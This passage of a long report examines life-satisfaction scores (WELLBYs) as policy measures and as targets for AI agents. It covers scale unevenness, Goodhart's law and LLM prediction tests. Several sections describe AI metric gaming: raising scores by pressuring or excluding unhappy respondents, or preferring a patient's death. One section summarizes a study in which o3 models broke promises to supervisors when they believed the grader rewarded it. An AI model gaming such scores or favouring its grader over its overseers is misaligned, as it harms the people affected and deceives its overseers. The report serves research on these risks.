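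Between the 2025 and 2026 versions of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur changed their conclusions about statistical significance. In the 2025 abstract, they said statistical inference became "unreliable" even when the steps on the scale were only modestly uneven. In the 2026 abstract, they call significance "largely robust". The results barely changed. In both versions, about 95% of the strongest estimates (*p* below 0.001) stay significant under any stretching of the scale, and estimates with *p* between 0.01 and 0.05 are very fragile. In the newer version, about 85% of those weaker estimates can lose significance under a plausible stretching. These results support trusting the strong estimates and treating the marginal ones as undecided.

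### Why relative sizes are less reliable

The relative sizes of effects hold up much worse. Nine studies in the database estimated the effects of both unemployment and household income. With equal steps, unemployment was associated with an average fall in wellbeing of 0.39 standard deviations, and a one-unit increase in log income with an average rise of 0.16. Under plausible stretchings of the scale, the average ratio between the two effects ranged from −2 to −5. Because income is in logarithms, a person's income would have to be multiplied by about 7 at one end of this range and about 148 at the other to make up for unemployment.

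In a much larger American dataset of 1.2 million respondents, the range was narrower. For someone with an income of $54,000, the pay rise needed to offset unemployment was $226,000 a year with equal steps, and between $186,000 and $312,000 with an index of up to 0.2. A government using these figures to price a job programme could be wrong by more than $100,000 per person.

Plant concluded in 2024 that plausible departures from equal steps would change few practical conclusions. That looks right for questions like whether unemployment is bad for people, but too optimistic for deciding how to divide a budget between job programmes and cash grants, which depends on the ratio of their effects.

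### People who answer only 0, 5 or 10

All of this assumes that a higher answer at least means a better life. In *The econometrics of happiness*, Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that this assumption can fail because some people simplify the scale to its bottom, middle and top. Someone whose life is really an 8 may round up to 10, while someone with a slightly better life answers 9.

The pattern appears in a Canadian survey of about 93,000 adults. Among people who hadn't finished high school, 9.1% answered 5 and 26% answered 10, compared with 3.7% and 20% of people with post-secondary education. In an international survey of 15-year-olds, those with lower maths scores were also more likely to choose 0, 5 or 10, so difficulty with numbers is a likely cause.

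Barrington-Leigh built a statistical model with two kinds of respondents, those who use the whole scale and those who use only three numbers. It estimated that 14% of Canadians were in the second group. The model then worked out what they would have answered on the full scale, which changed some familiar results:

| Effect on life satisfaction in Canada | Ordinary estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
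| Finishing high school | −0.075 | +0.060 |
| Post-secondary education, in addition | +0.038 | +0.17 |
| Household income (log) | +0.53 | +0.62 |

(The estimates come from a model of the odds of giving a higher answer, so they aren't points on the scale.)

Economists have long puzzled over why education seems to do so little for life satisfaction once they control for income. Part of the answer may be that less educated people are more likely to round an 8 or a 9 up to 10. In Australian data, correcting for this roughly doubled the estimated effect of income and removed most of the apparent harm from finishing high school.

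The bias from rounding doesn't always go in the same direction. About 31% of British workers used only three numbers to rate their satisfaction with their pay, but the correction hardly changed the results because people rounded down about as often as they rounded up. So analysts can't apply a standard correction to every survey. They also have to use a model to estimate which 10s are rounded and which come from people who are completely satisfied, based only on the pattern of answers.

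This could matter a lot for charities that work where people have had little schooling. If ordinary estimates also understate the effect of income there, they make cash transfers look less effective than they are. But low schooling may not always lead to this kind of rounding. In the small farming and foraging societies described earlier, answers didn't cluster at the top, middle and bottom of the scale.

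### When a point matters more to the worse off

Even if every step is the same size, a society may care more about raising someone from 2 to 3 than from 8 to 9. Philosophers call this view prioritarianism. It concerns how much a gain should count, so it is separate from linearity, which concerns how big the gain is.

If the steps in the example are equal but gains to people below 5 count double, policy A is worth 4 and policy B 1.5. If true wellbeing is instead *r*²/10, B produces 1.94 times as much wellbeing as A, and someone who gives the worse-off person's gain a little under double weight will think the two policies are equally good.

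Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, tried to measure how much extra weight people want to give the worse off. They described five imaginary lives to 300 UK adults, who typically rated them 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Participants then acted as policymakers choosing between two policies. For example, one policy would give everyone the life rated 6, while the other would give some people the life rated 8 and the rest the life rated 4. The policy would affect the participants too, but they didn't know whether they would win or lose.

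The researchers began with half the population losing and lowered that share until the participant accepted the unequal policy. Someone who is indifferent when a share *p* loses must weigh each loss (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as each gain. If they are indifferent when one person in seven loses, they weigh each loss six times as much as each gain.

The median participant gave losses about 6.1 times as much weight as gains when choosing for society, and 2.2 times when making similar gambles with their own life. In choices that didn't involve death, 87% of participants showed some aversion to inequality. This aversion had almost no correlation with their politics (−0.05), which is surprising given how much people disagree about income inequality.

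The result is good evidence that most people don't want governments to maximize only average life satisfaction. The median of 6.1 is much less useful. It was the same for three consecutive gambles, covering lives from 2 to 10. If each two-point step up mattered 6.1 times less than the one before, moving one person from 2 to 4 would be worth over 200 times as much as moving another from 8 to 10, which few people would accept. More likely, participants strongly disliked choosing a policy that left some people worse off, wherever on the scale those people were.

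The experiment also can't fully separate participants' ethical views from how they read the scale. A participant may refuse to risk a 4 for the chance of an 8 because the fall from 6 to 4 seems bigger than the rise from 6 to 8. That judgement about step size would affect choices about one's own life just as much. Only the extra caution on behalf of others, the difference between 2.2 and 6.1, looks like a separate concern, and even that could be a reluctance to gamble with other people's lives. An analyst who corrected the scores for uneven steps and then applied these weights could easily count the unevenness twice.

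Cooper and colleagues also calculated what level of satisfaction, if everyone in the UK had it, would be as good as the actual distribution, which has an average of 7.45. The answer was between 5.69 and 6.99, depending on the method. Some of the gambles involved risks as low as one in a million, and people tend to overreact to small probabilities. A standard adjustment for this raised the range to about 6.7 to 7.2. The researchers recommend that any AI system that needs such weights operate only under human supervision.

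### Whether equal steps are good enough for comparing charities

In March 2026, The Unjournal held a workshop on whether funders can compare charities by adding up WELLBYs on the assumption that every step on the scale is equal. Its briefing sets out the problem without giving a verdict, but it includes a personal note by David Reinstein, who thinks this assumption, linearity, is the least plausible of the main ones and the most important. Reinstein argues that adding and averaging scores isn't meaningful if linearity fails.

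Life satisfaction scales seem useful even if their steps are somewhat unequal. A ruler with slightly uneven centimetres still gives a useful measurement, and Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiment suggests that most people's scales are moderately uneven. The practical question is which comparisons are large enough, or similar enough, to survive.

The briefing distinguishes comparisons within one trial from comparisons across studies. A single trial balances how people in each group use the scale, and it can also protect a comparison from uneven steps. Suppose researchers randomly assign people in the same Kenyan villages to therapy or cash, and both programmes move people from about 3 to about 4. That step is worth the same for both programmes, so its value cancels out of the ratio of their effects. If the therapy instead helps people at 3 and the cash helps people at 7, the ratio depends on how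 much a step at 3 is worth relative to a step at 7.

Most real comparisons use results from different studies. Trials of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, found that life satisfaction rose by 0.17 standard deviations after about nine months and 0.08 after about three years. The main trial of Friendship Bench, a therapy programme in Zimbabwe, measured symptoms of mental illness at six months. Comparing the two therefore raises the same problems of conversion and duration as GiveWell's dispute over StrongMinds.

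These problems may well matter more than uneven steps. In one of the briefing's examples, a programme that adds 0.5 points for two years produces 1 WELLBY per person, and one that adds 0.3 points for five years produces 1.5. If the second programme's benefits fade after three years, it produces 0.9, less than the first, even if the scale is linear.

Uneven steps also have a limited effect on some comparisons between saving lives and improving them. If the neutral point is 2 and the steps are equal, an extra year of life at 5 is worth 3 times as much as a year of therapy that raises someone from 4 to 5. With the two strongly bent curves from the example, it is worth 2.3 or 3.5 times as much. The neutral point matters more. With equal steps, raising it from 0.5 to 2.5, the range that the surveys support, lowers the ratio from 4.5 to 2.5.

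A funder using WELLBYs as a check could rerun each comparison with a few curves of this kind, which takes minutes. If one charity does ten times as much good as another on every curve, the funder needn't worry about uneven steps. If it does only 1.33 times as much, like policy A, the funder should treat the two as tied and choose on other grounds.

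## What theory predicts when a wellbeing score is optimized

A life satisfaction score can be good enough for research but still be bad to maximize. Errors that average out in a survey of a large group can mislead an agent that looks for whatever scores highest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Picking the best of 1,000

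Suppose an AI agent compares 1,000 health programmes. Their true benefits *G*, relative to the average programme, follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The agent sees only a measured benefit *M*, which includes an independent, normally distributed error *ξ*, also with a standard deviation of 1:

*M* = *G* + *ξ*

The standard deviation of *M* is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top programme should score about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Benefit and error have the same variance, so on average the benefit is half the score, or about 2.3 for the top programme.

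The agent has still chosen well. A benefit of 2.3 is much better than the average programme's 0, and about 70% of what a perfect measure would have achieved. But it is 2.3 less than anyone expecting 4.6 would have hoped for, and this shortfall grows with the number of options, from 1.1 with 10 programmes to 2.3 with 1,000 and 3.4 with a million.

Smith and Winkler, who named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006, give an even simpler example, which the online entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes. Three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, even though the option it describes is worth zero.

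The standard correction shrinks each estimate towards the average, and shrinks noisier estimates more. Suppose one programme scores 4 in a small trial and another scores 3 in a large trial, and the standard deviation of the error is 2 in the small trial and 0.5 in the large one. If true benefits are distributed as before, the best guesses are 4/(1 + 2²) = 0.8 for the first programme and 3/(1 + 0.5²) = 2.4 for the second, so the second is a much better choice.

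This works well for random error if the agent knows how large the error is, but badly when a programme teaches people to rate the same life more generously. The resulting bias will appear in every trial, so a larger trial will only make the agent more confident in the inflated estimate.

### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are rarely very large. Suppose instead that five of the 1,000 programmes add 10 to their scores without doing any extra good. The winner now scores about 11.6 but delivers a benefit of only about 0.8, because the agent is in effect choosing only among those five. If just one programme has such an error, the agent will almost certainly pick it, and that programme's expected benefit is zero.

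Errors have a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true benefits, raising the score an option must reach eventually brings the expected benefit back to the average of all options, which is no better than choosing at random. If the errors have a light enough tail and benefits have no upper limit, the expected benefit keeps rising. Both results assume that error and benefit are independent.

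Selection can also do harm on the way to becoming pointless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, where pushing the measure higher stops helping, from a strong version, where it makes things worse. The strong version can occur when errors follow a power law, because an error that is known to be large is then likely to be much larger still. Among options that score above a threshold *m*, those with true benefit *g* have an expected score of:

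*m* + (*m* − *g*)/(*β* − 2)

Here *β* describes how quickly large errors become rare. With *β* at 3.5 and a threshold of 4, a worthless option that passes the threshold scores 6.7 on average, while one with a benefit of 1 scores 6.0. The worthless option needed a larger error to pass the threshold, so it probably exceeded it by more. An agent that chooses the highest score will tend to choose the worse option.

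El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a strict rule of thumb from this. If measure and goal have a correlation of 0.9, one shouldn't select more narrowly than about the top half. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. This is too cautious as general advice. The correlation in the first example is only 0.71, yet choosing one programme in 1,000 still worked well because the errors were normally distributed. There is also what *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls a benign case, where the true benefits have a heavier tail than the errors. If a few programmes really do hundreds of times more good than the rest, a high score probably belongs to one of them.

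One person's life satisfaction answer can't be wrong by more than 10 points, so the error in a survey average can't be truly heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result. But a total in WELLBYs has no such limit, because it multiplies points by people and years. An agent could overestimate how many people a programme reaches, or how long its effects last, by a factor of a thousand. Such errors are less of a concern for programmes that imitate existing ones than for bold ones, so the boldest projections deserve the most suspicion.

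The assumption that errors are independent of benefits is also doubtful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) found that dropping it changes little when benefits and errors both have light tails, but it can matter enormously when errors have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, and maximizing the measure then makes the expected outcome infinitely bad. A wellbeing score could have a milder version of this problem, because a government that frightens people into answering 10 makes their lives very bad and the error in their scores very large.

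### Raising the score without improving lives

The errors described so far exist before the agent does anything. By acting on the world, the agent can also create new errors in several ways.

An AI optimizing a life satisfaction score can raise it without improving how people live. It can change what the points on the scale mean to people, which is deliberate scale norming. A public campaign telling everyone that 8 is a normal score might do this. The AI can also lower people's expectations so that they are satisfied with less, or pressure respondents, for instance by sending an interviewer from the office that pays their benefits.

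An optimizer can raise the average score by changing who answers the survey. In a district where 900 people are at 7 and 100 are at 3, the average is 6.6. If the survey misses half of the unhappy group, the average rises to 6.8. *Subjective Well-Being and Policy* (Frey and Gallus, 2013) describes how a government could do this. It could leave out prisoners, follow up with people who haven't replied only in areas where it expects high scores, and discard very low answers as insincere. If that failed, it could switch to a different happiness index on which the results looked better.

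The agent can also change who exists. Take a population with nine people at 7 and one at 2. The table shows how four changes affect the average score and the yearly total of WELLBYs, with the neutral point at either end of the range that the surveys best support:

| Change | Average | Total, neutral point 0.5 | Total, neutral point 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person at 2 improves to 5 | +0.30 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
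| The person at 2 dies | +0.50 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| One new person at 4 | −0.23 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Ten new people at 3 | −1.75 | +25.0 | +5.0 |

An agent that maximizes the average score achieves a higher average if the unhappy person dies than if someone helps them. It also has a reason to prevent the birth of anyone who would score below the current average, even if that person would be glad to exist. An agent that maximizes the total tends to favor adding people. With either neutral point, it prefers adding ten people who score 3 to greatly improving the existing person's life.

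Maximizing the total doesn't protect the person at 2 if the neutral point is 2.5. Each extra year of their life then counts as 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, whether or not they want to live, so the agent would refuse them a life-saving treatment even if it were free. It would still prefer to raise them to 5, but if it can't find an affordable way to do that, their death improves its score.

Some of these effects are hard to foresee because people change in response to the agent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user, using a measure of satisfaction that underestimated how easily the user gets hooked on what they have already seen. Across the possible versions of the system, the correlation between measured and true satisfaction was 0.8. But the version with the highest measured satisfaction, 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986, although 56,539 was possible. El-Mhamdi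 and Hoang chose the numbers to illustrate the point, so the size of the failure means little. The simulation still shows why testing on old data isn't enough, since those data come from people the system hasn't yet changed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly concludes that a measure needs testing under the selection pressure it will face. It adds that some measures will pass and that stronger optimization doesn't always make things worse.

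### Should a government maximize happiness?

Economists debated much of this before anyone proposed having an AI system optimize a wellbeing score. In *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, Frey and Stutzer (2008) are enthusiastic about happiness research and think that surveys measure happiness reasonably well, but they argue against maximizing national happiness for three main reasons.

One argument is that governments don't want to maximize happiness. Politicians care about their own benefits and their party's ideology as well as the public's welfare. They pursue this mix of aims when they expect to win the next election easily, and pursue votes when they are in danger of losing. Either way, no one would carry out a formula for the happiest policy. Such a formula also reduces citizens to "metric stations" that supply data, when they should be arguing and voting.

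Another prediction is that the scores would stop being reliable. Governments have long manipulated the indicators by which people judge them. Some stopped counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce, and Greece and Italy used accounting tricks to meet the conditions for joining the euro. Citizens could distort the scores too. Frey and Gallus give the example of a left-wing voter under a right-wing government who protests by reporting that she is less happy than she is, with no downside for her.

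Their last reason is that maximizing happiness leaves important questions open. People adapt to many changes, and at least two-thirds of the benefit of a pay rise wears off after about a year because people want more. Suppose two people suffer the same injury in a car accident, and one adapts quickly. Should a court award that person less? Should people who are miserable about paying tax be exempt from it? A happiness score implies an answer to each question, but most people would want to debate whether that answer is right.

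Frey and Stutzer would use happiness research to compare institutions, such as different voting systems, and to inform public debate. They also support a national happiness indicator, or preferably several, with regional figures. Stutzer has since added that people value having a say in decisions for its own sake, so a policy chosen by formula could make them worse off than the same policy chosen by vote.

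*Wellbeing as the Goal of Policy* (2021) takes the other side, arguing that a government with several aims needs an overall criterion to weigh them against each other, and that the population's wellbeing is the most reasonable one. It also reports that wellbeing has more effect than any other outcome on whether governments get re-elected. It therefore recommends spending a fixed budget on whatever raises wellbeing most per pound.

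The point about elections is a good reply to the claim that politicians have no reason to care. Elections may also reduce the temptation to cheat, since people who feel miserable are unlikely to vote for a government because its index went up. But elections don't protect children, foreigners who depend on aid, or patients who have died. The point about needing a criterion is also right, since a health service has to compare hip replacements with therapy. But it can use WELLBYs to help with that comparison without giving anyone the job of maximizing the total.

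The argument that governments and survey respondents would manipulate a wellbeing score is plausible but rests mostly on analogy. Frey and Gallus's examples of governments manipulating statistics concern debt, deficits, unemployment and inflation, and the two economists have no data on how many people would lie about their happiness to make a political point. An independent statistics office could also prevent much of what they describe.

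The objection about selfish politicians is weaker for an AI agent, which needn't have a party or a private fortune to look after. But the objection about manipulation is stronger. If the agent searches through enough policies for the one with the highest predicted score, it may find one that raises the score by distorting the survey, even if nobody intended that.

### Learning to please the grader

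An agent could also learn to pursue high survey scores rather than wellbeing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests language models for something similar. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that has learned to do what its developers want will act the same as one that has learned to get high scores from the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

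To tell the two apart, the researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

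The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task finished, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it thought would score well.

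The same thing happened with trivial matters of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and even fictional EU laws. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between two of the other parties, so they weren't just becoming more responsive to authority.

These results are good evidence that training can produce the problem, but much weaker evidence about how often a wellbeing agent would have it. The tests involved coding and a few dilemmas about honesty, the trend was weaker or unclear in some of the coding tests, and the models hadn't had the safety training that developers normally add.

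Still, an agent trained to raise life satisfaction scores would be in a similar position, with the survey as its grader. If it had learned to improve lives, it would keep doing so in places the survey doesn't cover, but if it had only learned to raise scores, it would have no reason to. A good record in surveyed districts wouldn't show which it had learned. A better test would be to convince a copy of the agent that next year's survey will leave out care homes, then see whether it moves money away from them.

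### A superintelligence that ignores the survey

All of these failures come from trusting the score too much. *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (Metzinger, 2017) describes an agent that may make the opposite mistake. This imagined superintelligence fully respects human values and understands ethics better than people do. It studies how sentient beings actually feel and concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. It also concludes that people can't accept this because evolution has given them an "existence bias" that makes them cling to life at almost any cost.

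The argument's empirical premise is that suffering and frustration are much more common than the beings who experience them could discover, so that biological creatures almost never reach even a neutral balance. Its ethical premise is that suffering matters more than happiness, partly because suffering includes an urgent need for change that has no counterpart in joy. The superintelligence infers that its highest aim should be to minimize suffering, and observes that nobody can suffer from not existing.

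Each premise could support the conclusion alone if it were strong enough. If nearly every life contained more bad than good, even someone who weighed the two equally would think most lives not worth starting. If lives are mixed, the conclusion depends on the ethical premise that suffering counts more than happiness. A life that is 60% happiness and 40% suffering of the same intensity scores +20 if the two count equally and −20 if suffering counts double.

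The surveys don't support Metzinger's empirical premise. Only 16% of Americans reported more suffering than happiness, and people wanted to skip less than half of their waking hours. Metzinger's superintelligence would attribute these answers to bias, much as Benatar does, and it has data that people lack. But Metzinger stipulates what those data show. He says that the premise may be false, and that meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology might one day make it false for humans, though not for wild animals. He offers the scenario, which doesn't involve killing anyone, as a tool for thinking and assigns it no probability.

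Gloor gives the philosophical reply in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on reducing future suffering. He is sympathetic to giving suffering priority and thinks the idea of an existence bias has some merit. But he objects that the thought experiment is underdetermined, because there is no uniquely correct way to tell an AI to work out ethics.

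If an AI's creators tell it to infer people's values from their choices, it will see people choosing to live and will never conclude that they are biased. If they tell it to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, it has to choose among people's conflicting wishes, and there are many ways to do that. The AI can arrive at antinatalism only if its creators' instructions allow it. Gloor also objects that the scenario counts only how people feel and leaves out their goals and what gives their lives meaning.

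Metzinger could answer, correctly, that the amount of suffering in the world is a fact, whatever anyone programs. But how much weight to give suffering, and whether a wish to live is a mistake or a value, aren't facts of that kind, so someone has to choose. The same choice arises with ordinary survey data, such as the 8 given by the chronically ill woman who feels it would be ungrateful to say less.

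Gloor considers whether people should rule out any result like Metzinger's in advance. That would be safe, but it would also prevent us from discovering that we had been badly wrong. He prefers a cooperative project that helps people clarify their own values and then looks for a compromise with very broad support, comparatively little suffering and safeguards against disaster. Universal antinatalism would almost certainly lack that support. A compromise still has to settle whose views count and how much, and future people can't take part, even though the dispute is about whether they should exist.

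### What might help

Making the agent uncertain about the neutral point does not by itself solve the case of the person at 2. As with the choice between bednets and therapy, an agent that maximizes expected WELLBYs behaves exactly as if the neutral point were certain to be at its average estimate. The uncertainty helps only with a further rule, such as never treating a death as a gain unless it counts as one at every plausible neutral point. If plausible neutral points range from 0.5 to 2.5, an extra year at 2 is worth between +1.5 and −0.5, so the agent could not determine whether the year is a gain or a loss and would fall back on treating the patient. Someone still has to choose the range and the fallback, and the rule does nothing about distorted answers.

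Using several measures is more widely useful. Frey and Gallus recommend it because many indicators are harder for a government to manipulate than one, and because outsiders can notice when the indicators disagree. It also reduces ordinary error. If the agent in the first example averages four measures with independent errors, its top programme scores about 3.6 and delivers 2.9, compared with 2.3 for a single measure. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the programme delivers only about 2.5. Four questions to the same person probably share errors, so death rates or hospital records would add more than another question about happiness. But someone must decide how to weight the measures, and an agent that maximizes the combined index will look for the component that is easiest to inflate.

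A third approach is to limit how hard the agent optimizes. Instead of taking the top programme, it could choose at random from the top 10%. In the two versions of the example, the expected true benefits are:

| How the agent chooses | Normal errors only | Five scores inflated by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The highest score | 2.3 | 0.8 |

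Holding back loses nearly half of the benefit if the errors are harmless, but increases it by about half if they aren't. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' law. A capable enough agent that maximizes an imperfect measure causes a catastrophe unless the measure is specified in astronomical detail. If the agent's abilities are sufficiently constrained, however, some imperfect measure will improve on the present. The theorem doesn't specify where a health service should set its own limit.

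The form of the limit matters too. Developers often penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if errors in the score have a heavy tail, because the model can usually behave normally but very rarely do something with an enormous false score. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, so this may not be a common problem yet. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that choosing the best of a fixed number of options is safer under some kinds of heavy tail.

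*Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes setting the limit by experiment. Developers would check how well the score tracks true quality among the top candidates, and stop selecting at the point where it no longer does. This needs examples whose true quality is known. Developers can look up the right answers to maths problems, but for wellbeing they can only compare the score with another imperfect measure, such as a long interview, and the Austrian raters who read such interviews hardly agreed with each other.

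The last remedy is to use life satisfaction only as a check. The agent then gains nothing by raising the score above the level that triggers an alarm, which removes most of the reasons to inflate it. But the check becomes a target again if engineers train the agent on its results, as in the earlier health service example. Much the same happens if the agent can keep submitting new budgets until one passes. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of harmful budgets. If an agent submits 20 different harmful budgets, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the health service would need to limit resubmissions. Clinical need, or whatever else it bases the budget on, will also have errors that a life satisfaction survey may not catch.

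## Tests on AI models: predicting satisfaction, trading off lives and affecting users

Language models can already do parts of a welfare-maximizing agent's job. They can estimate how satisfied someone is, choose between outcomes that affect different people, and give advice that people act on. Researchers have tested all three abilities, but they didn't train any of the models to raise life satisfaction scores, so the results describe ordinary models rather than the optimizing agent of the earlier examples.

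### Predicting satisfaction from circumstances

Good national surveys are slow and expensive, and many poor countries rarely run them. If a language model could predict people's answers from their circumstances, an AI agent could estimate a life satisfaction score for anyone it had data on.

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B could predict people's life satisfaction. The models received facts about 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries, such as their age, education, income, health and how much freedom they felt they had.

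The models' predictions were wrong by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regressions. This is a fairly good result for the models, because the researchers fitted the regressions to the real answers of 80% of the sample but gave the models none. The prompts asked for a score from 0 to 10, while the World Values Survey uses a scale from 1 to 10, which may explain a little of the error.

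The models made their smallest errors for people who had answered 6 to 8 and their largest for those who had answered 4 or below, the people a health service would most want to find. The regressions had the same weakness, but it was less pronounced.

The models also gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom when predicting satisfaction, and too much to unemployment, poor health and the importance people placed on democracy. Three of the four predicted that satisfaction rises strongly with education, although the survey shows only a modest effect once income and other characteristics are held constant. An agent relying on these predictions would probably overrate programmes that keep people in school compared with cash transfers.

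Differences between countries mostly disappeared in the models' predictions, even though every prompt named the person's country. Among people with similar characteristics, the real gap between a country and the US ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. The predicted gap was usually between −0.5 and +0.5, and for Llama between −0.2 and +0.2. The models missed the unusually high satisfaction of Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians, and put people in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only a little below average.

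Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried to correct one of these errors by telling Claude that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than elsewhere. Claude had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were at least as satisfied as similar Americans. Afterwards, it put all four countries below the US, though not far enough. But the message also changed Claude's predictions for Latin American countries, which the message didn't mention. Someone without real survey data from those countries would have had no way of noticing.

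### Newer models and the missing unhappy people

In September 2026, Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, ran a similar test on six newer models. It covered 93,901 people in 66 countries and used fuller profiles, including material hardship, trust and religion. The aim was to find out whether the predictions vary as much as real answers do. The table gives the average standard deviation among people with similar incomes:

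| Source of the scores | Standard deviation | Spread lost |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 2.17 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.64 | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.02 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.98 | 55% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.95 | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.90 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 60% |

Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model makes one best guess per person. If people's circumstances explain a share *R*² of the variation in their answers, the best possible guesses have this spread:

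SD of guesses = √*R*² × SD of real answers

If people's circumstances explain a quarter of the variance in their answers, even the best predictions from those circumstances will have only half the standard deviation of the answers. Powdthavee found that regression predictions also varied less than the answers. The narrow spread makes the models' predictions a poor replacement for a survey, but it doesn't show that the models link circumstances to satisfaction incorrectly.

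This would be a problem for the health service described at the start, which monitors how many people score 4 or below. Suppose scores follow a normal curve with an average of 7. With the real spread of 2.17, about 12% of people score 4 or below, but with GPT-5.6 Luna's spread of 0.86, only about 0.2% do. If the service replaced its survey with simulated patients, it would conclude that it had almost no unhappy patients. Estimates of how many people are below the neutral point would be even less accurate, because they depend on still lower scores.

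The models were much better at predicting which groups' answers vary most. Real answers vary most among the poorest people, and all six models reproduced this. In the lowest income group, the spread was 45% above average for real respondents and 58% for Claude. In a second experiment, Powdthavee changed only the income in 2,000 profiles. Claude predicted 0.154 points more satisfaction for each step up the ten-step income scale, but its predictions didn't become steadily less varied as income rose. When the profiles left income out, Claude's predictions still varied most among the poorest people, in almost exactly the same pattern. This suggests Claude gets the pattern from other details that go with poverty, such as a person's job or whether they have gone without food.

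Powdthavee suggests that simulated answers could help researchers decide where to interview real people. But the comparison mainly covered variation within income groups, so it isn't evidence that newer models have stopped understating the differences between countries.

### Why simulated answers can't replace real ones

A model that predicts survey answers reproduces the faults in those answers. Even a perfect predictor would give the imaginary Peter a 7 and Anna a 5, although their lives are equally good.

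Sometimes we can't even tell whether a model has made a mistake. The models' predictions gave education more weight than it has in the survey data. But the Canadian correction for rounded answers also made education look more beneficial, so the predictions may have been partly right and the survey partly wrong. The predictions may also reflect a common belief that schooling is good for people. Comparing them with the same survey can't settle this.

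The models' errors add to any errors in the surveys. For example, a model that evens out differences between countries removes Latin America's extra half point, whether that half point comes from better lives or from people using the scale differently.

Simulated answers are especially unsuitable as a check, because a check has to be able to produce unexpected results. If a clinic closes and the patients' ages, incomes and jobs stay the same, a model given only those facts will predict the same satisfaction as before. If someone adds the closure to the profiles, the prediction will reflect what is in the model's training data about closures. Neither prediction is based on how these particular patients are coping.

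Satisfaction scores simulated by a language model would be an even worse target for an AI to optimize than real survey answers. Pataranutaporn and colleagues wrote fake research papers linking absurd habits to satisfaction, such as listening to unicorn voices or keeping a dinosaur as a companion, and put the papers in the models' prompts. GPT, Gemma and Llama then also changed their predictions for people with habits the papers never mentioned, depending on how similar the wording was. Claude's changes were not statistically significant. An agent that chose programmes by simulated satisfaction might be able to raise a programme's score by describing it in more promising words.

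### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Unlike predicting satisfaction, many real decisions require a model to favour some people over others, and models' choices imply views about whose welfare counts for more. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed a way to extract these views. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as receiving $5,000 or the discovery of a new particle, and required an answer of "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, 10 times in each order, because the order of the options can affect the choice.

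They then gave each outcome a utility, which is a number representing how strongly the model favours it. The chance that a model chooses *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here *μ* is an outcome's average utility, *σ* is how much that utility varies from one choice to the next, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the square root equals 1 and the model chooses *x* 84% of the time, *x*'s average utility is one unit higher than *y*'s.

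To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people in the outcomes and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

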